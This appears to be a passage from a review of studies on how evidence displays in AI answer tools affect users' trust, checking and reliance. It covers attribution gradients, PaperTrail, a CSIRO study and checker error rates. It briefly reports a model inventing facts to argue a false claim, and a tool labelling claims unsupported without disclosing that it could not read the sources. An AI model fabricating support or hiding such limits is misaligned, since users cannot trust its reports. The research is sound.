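With attribution gradients, the students opened excerpts in their sources a median of 20 times. With ChatDOC, they opened a median of two papers and asked an average of 2.4 questions. One student said that scrolling through the chatbot's answers "funneled me into agreement". Another pointed out that ChatDOC users had to think of questions that would bring up contrary evidence, whereas attribution gradients listed it. Of the eight rewritten claims that included evidence on both sides, six came from people using attribution gradients.

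The students also tried to recall whether ten pieces of evidence had appeared in their sources. They got 51.3% right with attribution gradients and 17.3% with ChatDOC, but the test favoured attribution gradients because the researchers chose the items using that interface's evidence list. These scores count "I don't recall" as wrong. Without those responses, about 85% of answers were right with attribution gradients and 43% with ChatDOC. Some ChatDOC users probably answered "no" about evidence that was in the papers but that they had never seen.

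### PaperTrail

Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested PaperTrail with 26 researchers and engineers at NASA. PaperTrail splits a chatbot's answer and the source papers into claims, then matches them. Cards in one colour show the papers' claims that the answer included, and red cards show relevant claims that it left out. A bar shows how much of the relevant material the answer covered. The comparison interface was already fairly detailed, because clicking a highlighted sentence brought up the exact source text.

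Participants edited two model-written drafts of about 300 words that discussed four papers on Mars exploration. One draft summarised the papers together, and the other defended one of them against possible criticism. The researchers suggested spending about 20 minutes on each draft.

Trust in the model averaged 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail and 4.22 with the simpler interface. Reliance was 0.75 and 0.73, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Martin-Boyle and colleagues calculated it from the number of words that people changed:

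Reliance = 1 − (words added, deleted or replaced ÷ words in the longer version)

They ignored common words such as "the" and changes in word endings.

This formula measures how much people edited, but not whether their edits improved the text. Suppose a draft wrongly gave Ganymede's diameter as 5,628 km. Someone who corrected only that figure would change one word and score about 0.99, almost the same as someone who had checked nothing. Someone who rewrote half the draft but left the wrong figure would score about 0.5 and look much less reliant. Martin-Boyle and colleagues didn't assess the edited texts, so PaperTrail may have improved people's edits without increasing how much they edited.

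The drop in trust is also hard to interpret. Any short answer leaves out relevant claims, so red cards can appear next to a good answer. The study didn't measure whether the chatbot's answers deserved less trust.

### Why people didn't edit more

Martin-Boyle and colleagues attribute the lack of change mainly to time pressure, slow responses and a complicated interface. More than half of the participants mentioned being short of time, and one wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint".

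PaperTrail answered its suggested questions instantly, but took about 90 seconds to answer a question that a participant typed. Participants sent an average of about four messages per task with PaperTrail, so if they had typed them all, they would have spent about six of their 20 minutes waiting. One participant, using a small laptop, could read only a line or two at a time in some panels. Participants rated PaperTrail as less usable than the simpler interface (4.48 compared with 5.05), although they didn't find the work more demanding.

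These explanations are plausible, but the study can't separate them. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest another possibility, that people left text alone because they trusted PaperTrail to warn them of problems. People who ignored the tools don't fully explain the result, because the analysis leaves out 12 of the 38 people who finished, including some who rushed through without using the tools.

The tasks probably explain much of the difference from the study of attribution gradients.

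| | Attribution gradients | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Examine one claim, then rewrite it | Edit a draft of about 300 words |
| What the evidence was attached to | The claim under examination | The chatbot's answers, not the draft |
| Waiting time for evidence | None, because it was ready in advance | About 90 seconds per typed question |
| Simpler alternative | A chatbot for questioning papers | Exact source text for each sentence |
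| Main outcome | Quality of the rewritten claim | Number of words changed |

The second row may matter most. To correct a mistake in the draft, a PaperTrail user had to suspect a statement, ask the chatbot about it, check the evidence for the chatbot's answer, and then go back and edit the draft. A student using attribution gradients already knew which claim to examine and could open its evidence directly. The students also had to write a new version of the claim, while PaperTrail users could leave the draft as it was.

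Attribution gradients might have done worse with a realistic delay. Kambhamettu and colleagues say their software is too slow for current answer engines, and that they used the strongest model available to them to estimate the most the design could achieve.

### Passages compared with a model's verdict

More detail can mean more source text or more interpretation of it. *To Believe or Not To Believe*, by Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at the Australian research agency CSIRO, compared the two. A model extracted details such as a study's location and main finding from three news articles about threatened animals. The researchers made 30% of these details wrong, for example by changing a study's location from Scotland to Alberta.

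The study had 162 participants, randomly divided into three groups of 54. One group checked the answers against the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched each answer's keywords, and the third read a model's explanation of whether the answer was right. The last two groups couldn't open the article.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
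| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the extracted answers (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Correct answers accepted (estimate) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers caught (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 40% |

The last two rows are estimates from the overall figures. Accuracy and acceptance both include the correct answers that people accepted, so subtracting one from the other leaves only what people did with the wrong answers:

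Wrong answers caught = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) ÷ 0.6

Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, but people who had explanations did badly on wrong answers. They accepted nearly every answer, which kept their overall accuracy up because most answers were right. If half the answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, accuracy would have been about 69% with explanations and 82% with either kind of source text.

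The test put explanations at a disadvantage because the researchers had told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, though its output sometimes included objections anyway. Participants, however, believed that a second AI was checking whether the answers were right. A model that actually checked them would probably mislead people less often.

However, people with the three paragraphs rejected about 16% of the correct answers, compared with 9% for people with the article, perhaps because the paragraphs didn't always contain enough to confirm an answer. They were also somewhat less accurate on lists and summaries, though this difference could be due to chance.

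Irons and colleagues suggest explanations that argue both for and against an answer. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had already tried this in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, using GPT-3.5, which is now obsolete. In each group, 16 people judged whether difficult claims were true. The table shows their accuracy when the model's ordinary, one-sided explanation reached the right verdict and when it reached the wrong one.

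| What people saw | Explanation right | Explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| One explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |

Having the model argue both sides of a claim reduced the harm from wrong explanations but removed most of the benefit of right ones. The model could make a convincing case for a false claim by inventing facts. For example, it supported a claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins, while its opposing argument correctly placed him fifth. Overall, people did no better with the two-sided arguments than with plain passages. They took about two and a half minutes per claim with passages and one minute with a single explanation.

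Attribution gradients also show both sides, but they use excerpts from papers instead of invented arguments. If there is no evidence against a claim, the bar can stay empty.

### When the evidence labels are wrong

Models generate the labels in these displays. In the study of attribution gradients, another doctoral student reviewed the 113 excerpts that participants could see, excluding those from unfolded citations. Kambhamettu and colleagues' percentages imply that the software labelled 102 excerpts as supporting a claim and 11 as contradicting it. The reviewer agreed with all 11 contradicting labels but only 73.5% of the supporting ones. Most of the excerpts whose labels the reviewer disagreed with were relevant to the claim but gave no specific evidence for it.

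At that rate, a bar showing 20 supporting excerpts would include about five that don't support the claim. The software was also poor at recognising original evidence. Only 36.4% of the supporting excerpts it labelled as a paper's own evidence contained original data or results, while another 40.0% were arguments, summaries or interpretations. The review covered only excerpts the software found, so it can't show how much contrary evidence the software missed.

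The students still wrote better claims, perhaps because they read the excerpts as well as the labels. Someone who looked only at the bars could not have caught these errors.

Mistakes can enter before a model judges any evidence. *FACTS & EVIDENCE* (Boonsanong, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that splits a text into claims, searches the web for each, and colours sentences by the share of evidence that supports them. The researchers examined 30 of its wrong verdicts and traced 53.3% to the search, 26.7% to how it split the text into claims, and 20.0% to the final judgement. In an example about Java tea, a herbal drink, the tool turned one sentence into a claim that "it" was a traditional treatment for swelling, without naming the tea. The tool also retrieved a passage about unflavoured black tea. It used older models, but newer ones still depend on the search finding the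 right text.

A tool can also mark a claim as unsupported because it couldn't read the whole source. The tool in *RefVerifier* (2026), which checks the references in scientific manuscripts, retrieved only the public first pages of some paywalled papers and labelled the claims "Not Supported" instead of warning that it couldn't read the full papers. PaperTrail has a similar problem, because its users can't easily tell whether a flag means that the model made a mistake or that the source papers don't cover the point.

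Recent models are fairly good at judging whether a text supports a claim when they have the right text. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), two people labelled 70 pairs of medical claims and quotations as fully supported, partly supported or neither. One agreed with a model's labels 91.4% of the time and the other 88.6%, and they agreed with each other 91.4% of the time. Whenever either person disagreed with the model, the model was stricter. Other models are more lenient. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) reports that Grok 4.1 Fast tended to accept unsupported claims, while GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that one annotator considered supported. The same answer could therefore show more or fewer warnings depending on which model a company chose to check it.

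A checker that labels claims as supported or unsupported can produce many false alarms even if it is right 90% of the time. Suppose an answer engine makes 100 claims and its sources fail to support 11 of them, the same share as in the large audit of Google's AI Overviews. If the checker is right 90% of the time on both kinds of claim, it would flag about 10 of the 11 unsupported claims, but also about 9 of the 89 supported ones. Nearly half of its warnings would be wrong, and readers might learn to ignore them. Only about 1 in 80 of its "supported" labels would be wrong.

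### Who looks at the detail

A detailed display helps only people who use it, and most participants in these studies had a reason to. The students had instructions to review evidence, and the people in the CSIRO study were paid to judge every answer. In ordinary use, a reader of an attribution gradient would have to click three times to see an excerpt. The undergraduates in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, who had no instructions about references, seldom looked at them. They were mostly satisfied even with chatbots whose references were less accurate, such as Qwen, so a company may not learn from satisfaction surveys that its citations are poor.

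People look at evidence much more often when it is part of the task and easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, 208 people decided whether to use an AI system's verdict on a claim or do more research. They could open two evidence documents in the same window. 64% opened both for every claim, and only three people never opened any. By contrast, most people in Kim and colleagues' experiment never followed a link to an outside source.

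Adding a written explanation made people less likely to open all the evidence. Of those who saw an explanation, 55% to 57% did so, compared with 83% of those who saw only the verdict and how certain the system was. A generated note like the one in attribution gradients could have the same effect if it appeared before the excerpt instead of beside it.

Opening the evidence didn't ensure a good decision either. When the system's verdict was wrong, people still chose to use it 36% of the time, and this rate didn't differ significantly between those who saw explanations and those who didn't.
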